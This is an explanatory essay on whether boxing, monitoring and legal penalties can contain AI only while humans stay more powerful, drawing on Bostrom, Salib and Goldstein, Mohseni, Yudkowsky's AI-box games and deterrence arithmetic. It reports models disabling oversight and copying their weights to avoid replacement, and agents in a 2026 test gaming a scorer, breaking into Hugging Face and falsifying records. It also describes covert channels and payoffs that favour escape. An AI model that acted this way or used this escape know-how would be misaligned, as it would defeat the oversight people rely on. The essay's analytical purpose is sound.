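# Does AI containment work only while humans stay more powerful than the AI?

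## What the assumption says and what "more powerful" means

AI containment means restraining an AI from outside. A developer may run a system on a computer with no network connection. A legislature may forbid companies to release systems that fail a safety test, and a court may punish whoever breaks the rule. These measures are attractive because they should work whatever the AI wants, and nobody can yet check reliably what an AI wants. Saying that an AI "wants" something does not imply that it is conscious. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use "goal" to mean that a system's actions tend to bring about certain states of the world and not others.

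Containment usually depends on the assumption, which its advocates seldom state, that the people containing an AI will stay more powerful than it for as long as they need to contain it. This is the stable power asymmetry assumption, and most of the dispute is about whether the asymmetry is stable. Critics can accept that humans are more powerful now and still doubt that they will remain so as the systems improve.

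In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT, and Salib and Goldstein cite the announcement to show how completely humans control such systems. But if a later model learned of such a plan in advance and copied itself to rented machines in several countries, the company's switch would turn off only one copy among many. Parts of this behavior have already appeared in tests. Salib and Goldstein describe two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with other goals would replace them. Some of the models tried to disable their oversight, or to copy what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. OpenAI's announcement is therefore weak evidence that a company could retire a model that resists, because the models it retired did nothing to prevent it.

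Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, restates Turing's problem as "retaining power, forever, over entities that are far more powerful than ourselves".

### Limiting what an AI can do, or choosing what it wants

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the ways of controlling an advanced AI into two groups. Capability control restricts what the AI can do (EA Forum, *Capability control method*), and motivation selection influences "what the AI wants to do" (EA Forum, *Motivation selection method*). Motivation selection includes writing goals directly into the system, giving it only modest goals, and starting with a creature that has decent motives and making it smarter.

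The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* summarizes four kinds of capability control. Boxing minimizes contact between the AI and the outside world. Stunting limits the AI's faculties or information. Tripwires test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it exceeds some limit. Incentive methods arrange the AI's environment so that cooperation is in its interest, using punishment, social repercussions or rewards.

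Boxes are clearly a form of capability control. Rules with penalties also count, as incentive methods, though they fit less neatly because a penalty leaves the AI able to do the forbidden thing and changes only the consequences. One commenter on *Superintelligence 13* noticed this and described incentives as a change in the world that alters which actions achieve an unchanged goal. The imperfect fit hardly matters for the question of power, because a penalty, like a box, leaves the AI's goals unchanged and restrains it only while somebody is able to impose the penalty. Regulation mostly addresses companies, but it also depends on an official who can make a company box, stunt or turn off its system.

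Motivation selection also depends on power, in this case the developers' ability to shape the system while they are building it. According to a summary of Bostrom's chapter published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he held that either kind of control has to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain. But if the right aims take hold, nobody has to keep enforcing them, whereas containment has to be enforced continuously. The stable power asymmetry assumption is therefore mainly a problem for containment.

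Some readers of Bostrom thought the difficulty was overblown. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who wanted more thought about ways to pull the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. It also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. These are good answers for a system that runs in one known place and depends on the engineers who look after it. They are little help with the copied model in the example above, because they assume the point in dispute, that people still have the access they need to shut it down or reprogram it.

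### Capability is only one part of power

Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. On that definition, keeping power over machines far more powerful than oneself is close to a contradiction. The idea makes sense if "far more powerful" means far more *capable*, or able to achieve more with given resources. The open question is whether greater capability must bring greater power.

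It need not do so at once. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security holes that the company judged it too dangerous for public release. The people who took that decision could probably not match the model at the work. They could withhold it all the same, because they held the weights and the machines. (Capability itself is no single quantity either. Russell points out that AI systems differ so much from one kind of task to another that one scale of intelligence does not fit them.)

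The staff at Anthropic had power through their position, which means control of the switch, the servers, the passwords and the money. Much of that control rests on law. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI system is the property of its maker, who may copy, limit or destroy it at will. If a system resisted, they expect that a broad range of people, including government actors, would step in on the company's side. The staff do not have to be stronger than the AI themselves, because the police and the courts back them.

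Power also depends on allies, and humans can count on one another less than the word "humans" suggests. A political scientist commenting on *Superintelligence 13* complained that people in these discussions keep saying "we", as if there were one side, when politics always involves several, each with its own secrets and partly conflicting values. Shutting down a power station requires the agreement of whoever runs it, and an AI that is useful to a rival company or another government may have human allies.

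Independence is the fraction of its full output that an AI could still produce without human cooperation. At an independence of 0.3, an AI would lose 70 percent of its output if humans generally refused to work with it, and at 1 it would lose nothing. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) builds a bargaining model around independence and keeps it strictly separate from capability. A highly capable system may still depend on human technicians to keep its chips supplied, which gives the technicians bargaining power over it.

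Another factor is the cost of conflict, which is what a party loses if cooperation breaks down, with or without violence. The same loss matters less to a larger party. If humans can destroy 100 units of an AI's output, an AI that produces 200 units stands to lose half of its output, while one that produces 10,000 stands to lose only 1 percent, even though humans are equally strong in both cases. The weaker side's leverage consists of what it can withhold and the damage it can do. Mohseni adds three factors that neither of these covers, namely patience, speed of action and the ability to make binding commitments.

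An AI can therefore be cleverer than its keepers but less powerful. It is harder to say how long this can last. Mohseni assumes that an AI's independence rises with its capability and that the damage humans can do falls relative to what the AI produces, but acknowledges that the model does not establish either point. The assumptions are plausible, since AI that could do all human work, or robots that could run the whole computing supply chain, would end the AI's dependence on humans. But Mohseni also allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end. Much of the case against containment rests on the empirical claim that greater capability brings greater power.

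### Low, moderate and high power

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by how well humans can control them. A low-power system is one that humans can reliably control, however badly its interests conflict with theirs. They put the systems of early 2026 in this class. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. It might need nothing from people and run no risk in attacking them, so law could do little to influence it.

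Moderate-power systems occupy a wide band between the two. Such a system has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but an all-out conflict might go badly for it, so it has a real choice about whether to try. Law can influence that choice through rights or duties, which is why Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to these systems. They expect moderate-power systems to predominate in the short and medium term. They also point out that a machine somewhat less clever than a person might qualify, since it can copy itself instantly and work around the clock.

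The scheme defines the low and high classes by who would win, but the moderate class by capability, as roughly human level with wide error bars. For the reasons just given, these two measures can classify the same system differently. A system with human-level ability but no access to anything beyond one machine is low-power in practice, and Salib and Goldstein say that even a superintelligent AI need not be high-power while people still have something to offer it. It is safer to read all three classes as descriptions of the relationship between an AI and people. The company's model in the opening example could then move from low to moderate power without becoming more intelligent, because somebody gave it a bank account and a way to rent servers.

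### Three readings of the assumption

"Containment works only while humans stay more powerful" can mean at least three things, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

On the *superiority reading*, humans can restrain an AI only if they could beat it in a contest. This strict form of the assumption best fits boxes and off switches, because they are meant to work without the AI's consent.

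Under the *parity reading*, restraint requires only that neither side can get rid of the other without significant losses, either because they are about equally strong or because each needs what the other supplies. Human rules are the usual model because they bind people who are roughly equal in power.

On the *coalition reading*, restraint needs only some group that sides against rule-breakers and is stronger than any one of them. Humans might be junior members of this group, with other AIs supplying most of its strength. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for something close to this. *Superintelligence 13* reports his argument that it matters more for AIs to share human institutions, and to use them to keep the peace among themselves, than to have the right values. Hanson thinks people trust their neighbors because of shared institutions, not because they are sure of their neighbors'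 values.

Some invented numbers show how the readings differ. Suppose humanity has a strength of 10. Against an AI of strength 8, all three conditions can hold. Against an AI of strength 11, humanity is no longer superior, but a fight would still be ruinous for both sides, so parity may be enough to contain the AI. Against an AI of strength 30, parity is gone too, unless the AI still depends on people. A coalition of humans and other AIs with a combined strength of 45 could still contain it if the other AIs were willing. Real power can't be reduced to one number, but the example shows that containment depends on power under every reading, though the readings differ on whose power counts and how much is enough.

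### Payoffs, repetition and bargains

Arguments about the three readings often borrow from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. The table gives the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein use for humans and a misaligned AI under present law, with the AI's payoff first in each cell. Humans "attack" by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it totally, and the AI attacks by doing anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. "Ignoring" means leaving the other side alone.

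| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Mutual attack is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet each side would get three times as much if both ignored each other. A game whose payoffs fall in this order is a *prisoner's dilemma*, whatever the exact figures.

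The AI's power changes the payoffs in the table. If the AI is so weak that its attacks always fail, its top row falls to about zero and attacking never beats leaving humans alone. If it is so strong that it wins whatever humans do, it gets about 5,000 in both columns. In a middle case, a surprise attack brings only 2,500 because the victim can do a lot of damage while losing, and mutual peace becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual attack. Salib and Goldstein concede that relations between humans and AIs might take this form, which theorists call an assurance game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape. The table has only two players, so it cannot represent the coalition reading.

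*Repeated play* can change the result. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, and each ignores the other until one attacks, after which both attack forever. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Lasting peace is worth 3,000/(1 − δ). Attacking now brings 5,000 once and 1,000 in every later round, which is worth 5,000 + 1,000δ/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. At δ = 0.9, peace is worth 30,000 and attacking is worth 14,000.

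The calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Salib and Goldstein describe attacks as attempts to disempower the other side permanently, because a partial attack invites a counterattack. If an attack succeeds permanently and yields 5,000 in every round from then on, it beats 3,000 a round at any discount factor, so patience no longer prevents attacks. Their remedy is to raise the value of peace through trade. Repetition restrains the stronger side only to the extent that the weaker side can survive a first attack or has something to offer that the stronger side would miss.

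In bargaining, the *disagreement point* is what each party ends up with if they reach no deal. If failure means mutual attack, it is 1,000 each in the table, and neither side will accept less. If the AI then grows stronger, failure might leave it with 4,000 and humans with 200, while a deal would still produce 6,000 in all. The deal would create a surplus of 1,800, and splitting that surplus evenly would give the AI 4,900 and humans 1,100. Humans would gain by signing, since they would otherwise get 200. But if they had 2,000 before the AI existed, they would have lost almost half of it. Mohseni stresses the difference between the disagreement point and the situation before AI, because a bargain can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both parties and still leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met.

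## Confinement: what a box needs from the people who keep it

Confinement does away with bargaining because the keepers put the AI where it cannot act on the world. In 1973, well before anyone built an AI that needed confining, the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run a program so that it could pass information only to its caller. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* traces the AI box back to that question and lists Lampson's rules for confining a program. Under the strictest rule, the confined program may not call any other program. A looser rule allows such calls, but the keepers must then confine every called program they don't trust. The caller also decides what may enter each channel out of the box, and a supervisor enforces the decision.

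A box for an AI consists of a physical barrier, a software barrier, a permitted output channel and the people who read the output. Each part relies on a different human advantage.

The physical barrier consists of a locked room, a missing network cable and a power switch. It relies on the guards' position outside the room, where they can keep the door shut without understanding the machine behind it. Greater intelligence doesn't give a program in that room any more physical reach. But the keepers have to think of every physical route out. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that could send hidden signals in Morse code through the processor's cooling fan if it controlled the fan's speed. Lampson called this kind of route a covert channel, because the designers never meant it to carry information. A channel designed for that purpose, such as a text terminal, is a legitimate channel.

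The software barrier, often called a sandbox, is a program that controls which files, machines and other programs the AI can reach. Large programs usually have flaws, so the barrier works only if its keepers are skilled enough to find the dangerous ones before the AI does. People are already losing that advantage in skill to models such as Mythos.

The permitted channel relies on the keepers' right to choose the questions, the form of the answers and how many answers to accept. A narrow channel helps by limiting how many different messages the AI can send. An AI that may only say yes or no can produce 1,048,576 different sequences over twenty answers. One page of free text allows far more, including any argument short enough to fit on the page.

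The readers rely on judgment. They have to notice when an answer is false or dangerous, or when its purpose is to influence them.

### Why a useful box has a hole in it

Suppose a laboratory asks a boxed AI to design a drug. If nobody ever reads the answer, the AI is safe but useless. If the chemists read the answer and make the drug, the AI has acted on the world through them. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) describe the same dilemma in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. Keepers who isolate the AI completely, for instance in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, give up its benefits. The paper also reports Bostrom's view that even a minimal communication channel cannot fully guarantee safety.

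Containment therefore depends partly on the chemists' judgment. They can safely let the answer out if they can tell a good design from a poisonous one. Otherwise they must throw it away, take it on trust or find a way to test it. Testing matters a great deal because a chemist can often test a drug that no chemist could have invented.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the purest form of this arrangement, an *oracle AI* that only answers questions. They reviewed various methods of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

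Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, was harsher, writing in *Dreams of Friendliness* that firm barriers work much better for boiling kettles than for minds faster and smarter than your own. Yampolskiy also thinks that long-term, secure confinement is unlikely, but hopes that a careful protocol will give researchers a little more time to find something permanent. That hope fits the stable power asymmetry assumption because it only requires the box to work for a while.

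### Talking the keeper round

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is a game he offered to people who insisted that no AI could persuade them to open the box, because they could always say no. He would play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, and would pay them if they had not released the AI by the end. He played the first two games in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let the AI out.

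The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second run make the test narrower than it sounds. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily opens the box, so tricks and real bribes do not count. A single gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI, must keep talking, and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. The AI player also supplies the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI.

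Neither player may reveal what was said without the other's consent. Yudkowsky wanted this rule so that outsiders could not read the winning argument and decide it would never have worked on them. The rule also prevents anyone else from learning why the argument worked. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that seems right.

Later games had mixed results. The AI player lost in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* and won in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Tuxedage reports one win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and rewrote the rules afterwards. These games show that one ordinary person can sometimes talk another into opening the box in one evening. They don't show how often a trained keeper would give in, because the players were volunteers who chose to write about their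 games.

These games could understate or overstate the risk to a real box. A real AI could be far more persuasive than any of the players, and it would have more than two hours. But the rules also remove the obvious defenses. One commenter on the frustrated player's post would respond to a real AI by thinking it over for a night and asking other smart people, which the game does not permit. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers, where the AI must convince either a majority or all of them, but left it to others to try. The games are therefore decent evidence against letting one person decide alone whether to release an AI. They are weaker evidence about whether containment requires humans to be more powerful than the AI, because the winning "AI" was only a human.

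### The argument from undecidability

Alfonseca and colleagues make a much more general claim, that nobody can contain a superintelligence even in principle. They start from the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. In the 1930s Turing and Alonzo Church showed that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can solve it correctly for every program and input.

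On their definition, a superintelligent machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it run otherwise. The strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), which determines whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D. They prove that no such function exists:

1. Suppose that Harm exists, and that it gives the right answer in finite time for every program and input.
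2. Take any program T and input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms humans.
3. T cannot hurt anyone by itself, because it is isolated from the outside world. So HaltHarm harms humans if T stops, and only then.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops. But T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

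"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends its argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence can simulate any other program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. The paper concludes that the containment problem is incomputable.

The proof is sound, but it does not show that any particular box will fail. It rules out a single procedure that works for *every* program, whereas keepers have one AI and one box, and many individual programs are easy to judge. The paper's own example is the *busy beaver*, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, but particular cases can be solved. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the five-state case was still open, with about 40 machines left to settle. In 2024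 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it with a proof checked by the program Coq (since renamed Rocq).

The definition of containment is also too demanding. It requires a strategy that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A cautious keeper can run only programs she can show are safe. She will refuse some harmless programs, which is a real drawback, but the theorem does not rule out this approach.

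In step 3, T can do no harm because it is isolated, so the proof assumes a working box. The keepers of a box don't have to predict what the program inside will do, because the box limits what the program can affect. They can also limit how long it runs. Nobody can always determine whether a program will ever stop, but keepers can find out whether it stops within an hour by running it for an hour and then shutting it off.

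The theorem's main weakness as support for the stable power asymmetry assumption, though, is that it has nothing to do with intelligence. HaltHarm could be ten lines long. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will follow. They doubt that this confidence extends to a superintelligence, and they may well be right. But the theorem applies equally to a phone app, so it cannot explain why containment would start to fail as AI overtakes people.

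They anticipate the reply that *formal verification* (proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification) gets around undecidability by dealing with restricted classes of programs and inputs. They answer that a superintelligence could not belong to a restricted class and still help with epidemics or climate change. This is a fair point about the AI, but the program that confines it is separate, and the keepers can make that program as simple as they like.

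### A wall can be simpler than what it holds

The best reason to doubt that keepers must be as clever as the AI they contain is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Likewise, a small program can mechanically check a proof written in a formal language, even if finding the proof took genius.

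Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) applies the point to proofs written by AI. It doesn't matter if the AI produces nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again. The checker is a small amount of code that people have verified, so slipping a false proof past it is virtually impossible. Kleppmann had honest mistakes in mind, but the reasoning also covers deliberate deception, since the checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why.

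Until recently this was mostly theory, because the proofs took too much work. The microkernel seL4, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of code, yet experts spent years proving that it meets its specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how quickly the effort required has fallen. Anthropic and the company Theorem took existing tests that feed odd inputs to 123 open-source libraries to see whether they crash, and turned the tests into mathematical statements about the compiled code. Claude wrote the proofs and the core of Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

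In Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of how the processor behaves. That is about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line. The system accepts a proof only if the checker passes it against a specification that has already been approved.

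Verification could strengthen both the sandbox and the output channel. Keepers could have an AI write the sandbox along with a proof that it lets nothing through, then check the proof instead of trusting the AI. They could also allow the confined AI to output only proofs, and have a program check each one and show them only whether it passed. Nobody would have to read a proof, even one of 6.5 million lines, so the AI could not use it to persuade its keepers to let it out, as the AI player tries to do in Yudkowsky's AI-box game.

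If "more powerful" means "more capable", the claim that containment works only while humans stay more powerful than the AI is too strong. Keepers can be much less capable than the AI, but they still need the power that comes from controlling the checker and the machine it runs on.

### What the proofs leave out

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the program will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The libraries could still have other bugs, and a program that never crashes could still let something out, which a sandbox must prevent.

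The proofs also leave out the physical hardware. They concern a mathematical model of a processor and of the Linux operating system. If a real chip behaves differently from the modeled one, or leaks information through heat or timing, the box may leak even though the proof is valid. Researchers can reduce how much they take on trust, but they still have to trust the physical chip. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), for example, reports a proof about a complete program in machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler that translated it.

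Specifications can be wrong too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) stresses that a checker cannot establish whether a formal model matches the real program or whether the specification states what people wanted. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of one widely used system, it returned essentially a textbook version, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to the actual code. In a test across leading AI models, the formal descriptions they wrote scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the real system.

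Tolmach and Klaus also describe an AI translator that received the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translator restricted x to whole numbers without saying so. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. An AI that earns its reward by completing proofs has a reason to weaken statements like this. Experts can miss gaps as well. Gunton describes a system whose makers had announced a project to formally verify its core components. People later discovered gaps in that system.

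Human skill therefore still matters, but the keepers now need it to write and read specifications. A containment rule such as "no information leaves except through this channel" means the same thing whether the program inside is a chess engine or a superintelligence, so this part of the keepers' task need not get harder as the AI improves. But nobody knows how to write a formal specification for the AI's output, such as "this business advice is honest" or "this drug will do no harm in twenty years". Protection against bad answers of this kind still depends on human judgment. Proofs about the software also can't stop an employee who has the password from letting the AI out.

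### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own.) OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and in August the evaluation organization METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the most detailed public study of a real containment failure.

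OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal service that, as METR understands it, nobody had explicitly designed to keep its users apart.

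About 1,200 agents found one another through it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Much of the effort was unnecessary, because they had already found a way to cheat but wrongly believed that the scorer would inspect their records and disqualify them.

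Most of this suggests that the box was badly kept. There was no strong barrier between the agents at that point, so they did not have to get past one. Lampson's looser rule from 1973, which covers this case, requires keepers to also confine any service that a confined program can call if they have no reason to trust that service as a barrier. The engineers could probably have closed this route by giving each agent its own copy of the service, which would not have required them to be cleverer than the agents.

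Capability still played a part. The agents got into another company's systems, and together they reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. A designer who considered only what a single agent could do with the shared service would have underestimated the danger.

The people reading the records had the most difficulty. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR warns that its data did not include a small fraction of the activity, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure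 was outside the scope of its investigation.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. This warning may be too gloomy about barriers, since engineers know how to build much better ones, but its pessimism about supervision is harder to dismiss. Separating the agents properly would have stopped them from organizing, but OpenAI would still have had tens of thousands of them to watch and far more text than its staff could read.

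## Rules and penalties: who is caught, who is punished and who is regulated

OpenAI's difficulty in reading its agents' records would have mattered even more if the company had relied on rules instead of barriers. Unlike a barrier, a threat of punishment works only if somebody is likely to notice the offense.

Economists usually write this as a condition, following Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment, which Salib and Goldstein cite. A rule deters someone who cares only about consequences if

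chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose an AI would gain 10 by secretly running a project of its own on its developer's servers, and would lose 100 if caught. A rule against this deters the AI only if the chance of detection exceeds 10 percent. At 5 percent, the AI expects to lose 5 and gain 10, so it breaks the rule. At 20 percent, it expects to lose 20, so it obeys. A harsher penalty can make up for poor detection. With a penalty of 1,000, a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough.

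*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) connects this way of thinking with the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who advised lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about its material consequences for him. This approach suits containment because the bad man doesn't have to agree with the rule, though he does have to want something the authorities can take away. Kolt doubts that threats of deletion or confiscation will necessarily deter AI agents, whose motives may differ greatly from those of people and companies. An AI that cared about neither money nor its own survival would be hard to punish, so whether penalties work depends a little on what the AI wants.

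### How a capability gap moves all three terms

Detection gets harder as the AI gets better at hiding. Kolt thinks superintelligent agents might avoid obvious violations and commit ones that people cannot easily detect. Current models often recognize when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes the tests less informative. Kolt also quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to maximize profit legally. Schneier guessed that people would never notice some of its tricks because they would be beyond human comprehension.

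The largest penalty people can impose also shrinks. Kolt's possible sanctions include disabling an AI, barring it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, modifying it and destroying it. All of these require some control over the AI, and Kolt warns that people may be unable to disable or destroy one that is more capable than they are. If an AI has ten copies running in different places and the authorities can find only one, deleting that copy may be only about a tenth as large a penalty as deleting all ten.

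The gain from breaking a rule rises as an AI becomes more capable, because it can do more with whatever it takes. Stolen computing time is worth much more to a system that can use it to earn money and rent more computers than to one that can barely use it. Salib and Goldstein therefore argue that penalties for AIs should depend on how far the violation helped the AI toward a position where nobody could govern it. They think ordinary damages are the wrong measure because these match the harm done, and an AI that quietly improves itself may harm nobody at the time.

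The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the three changes combine.

| | Chance of detection | Largest penalty | Gain | Expected penalty | Does the rule deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans far ahead** | 50% | 100 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| **Humans slightly ahead** | 30% | 60 | 20 | 18 | No |
| **AI ahead** | 10% | 20 | 50 | 2 | No |

The rule already fails in the middle row, while humans are still ahead. None of the three changes would have caused this alone. If detection alone or the penalty alone had fallen, the AI would expect to lose 30 for a gain of 10. If the gain alone had risen, the AI would expect to lose 50 for a gain of 20. A regulator who tracked just one of these numbers could easily miss when the rule stopped working.

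Better monitoring could make the rule in the middle row work by raising the chance of detection above a third. It could not do this in the bottom row, because the AI gains 50 and loses at most 20 even if somebody catches it every time.

These trends are not inevitable. Detection might even improve, because people can use AI systems to watch other AI systems, and developers have for several years used models to safety-test other models. Kolt thinks that AI agents working at superhuman speed could allow "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities discover and punish even trivial offenses. He mainly regards this as a threat to human freedom, but it would also make it harder for an AI to get away with disobedience. Salib and Goldstein suggest requiring AIs to log how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights, which would allow inspections that no human suspect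 has ever faced. All this helps only if the monitoring systems report honestly, and the AI agents that METR used to read OpenAI's records were often unreliable even without any sign that they were taking sides.

People can also try to keep the penalty high. Salib and Goldstein point out that the balance depends on human capabilities as well as the AI's, and that an imperfect off switch can still be useful. If an AI would lose 100 by being shut down and the switch works three times in ten, the AI still expects to lose 30 when somebody catches it and presses the switch.

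### An AI with nothing left to lose

So far the calculation has assumed that an AI does well if it obeys. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argue that a misaligned AI would not expect this. Its developer already wants to shut it down or retrain it, because a replacement with more suitable goals would be worth more. Threatening to shut it down for breaking a rule therefore adds little or nothing to what it already expects.

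This is a problem of *marginal deterrence*, the discouragement a penalty adds to whatever the offender already faces. The economist George Stigler explained that capital punishment leaves no room for it. If a thief will hang for the theft anyway, the threat of hanging gives him no reason to spare the witness.

Suppose an AI values staying in operation at 100, an offense would gain it 10, and the penalty is immediate shutdown. If the developer never retires obedient AIs, a detection rate above 10 percent deters the offense. If there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will soon replace the AI however it behaves, obedience is worth only 50 to it, and the detection rate must exceed 20 percent. At a 90 percent chance of replacement, obedience is worth 10, so even certain detection only cancels the gain, and above 90 percent no amount of monitoring deters the AI.

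The problem is worse if the offense is an escape that would prevent the replacement. An AI that faces a 95 percent chance of replacement has an expected payoff of 5 if it waits, but 10 if it tries to escape with a one-in-ten chance of success.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that humans cannot make such an AI worse off than it already expects to be. That is slightly too strong. A developer could threaten to spend money working against the AI's goals, although this would give the AI another reason to strike first. The argument also assumes that the AI must survive to achieve its goals. An AI would lose little by being replaced if its successor had the same goals. But developers usually replace a misaligned AI to get a successor with different goals, and misaligned AIs are the ones that most need containing. Good behavior also gives an AI little protection at present. OpenAI retired GPT-4o because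 it had newer models, even though GPT-4o had done nothing to resist.

An obvious remedy is to promise obedient AIs that nobody will shut them down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a legal right that still lets humans exploit the AI's labor. Under the payoffs they assume, humans do better by exploiting the AI whether it obeys or attacks. An exploited AI gets 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it attacks. It therefore has something to lose by attacking, so the two sides stay at peace and humans get 3,500.

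The peace is fragile. The AI would attack if obedience under exploitation were worth 900 to it instead of 1,500. Peace also depends on the AI believing the promise, and Salib and Goldstein see no way for humans to make it credible as AI capabilities improve.

They would instead let AIs own property and make contracts, mainly because of the gains from trade. Ownership would also help with punishment, because courts could take away only part of what an AI has. They could fine it a little for a small offense, or bar it from some kinds of business, as they might a dishonest lawyer. An AI facing a fine of 5 for one offense and 50 for another has a reason to stop at the lesser one.

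But property can also make an AI more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. These rules are sensible, but they are the ones an ambitious AI would gain most by breaking, so they would need especially good detection and heavy penalties.

### The state restrains the company, and the company restrains the AI

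Under present law, the state restrains the developer, and the developer restrains the AI. The law sets no penalties for the AI itself. A court can reach a developer's offices, bank accounts and directors without understanding the developer's model or being able to overpower it.

Three American states have passed laws of this kind for the most advanced, or "frontier", systems. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must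 report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

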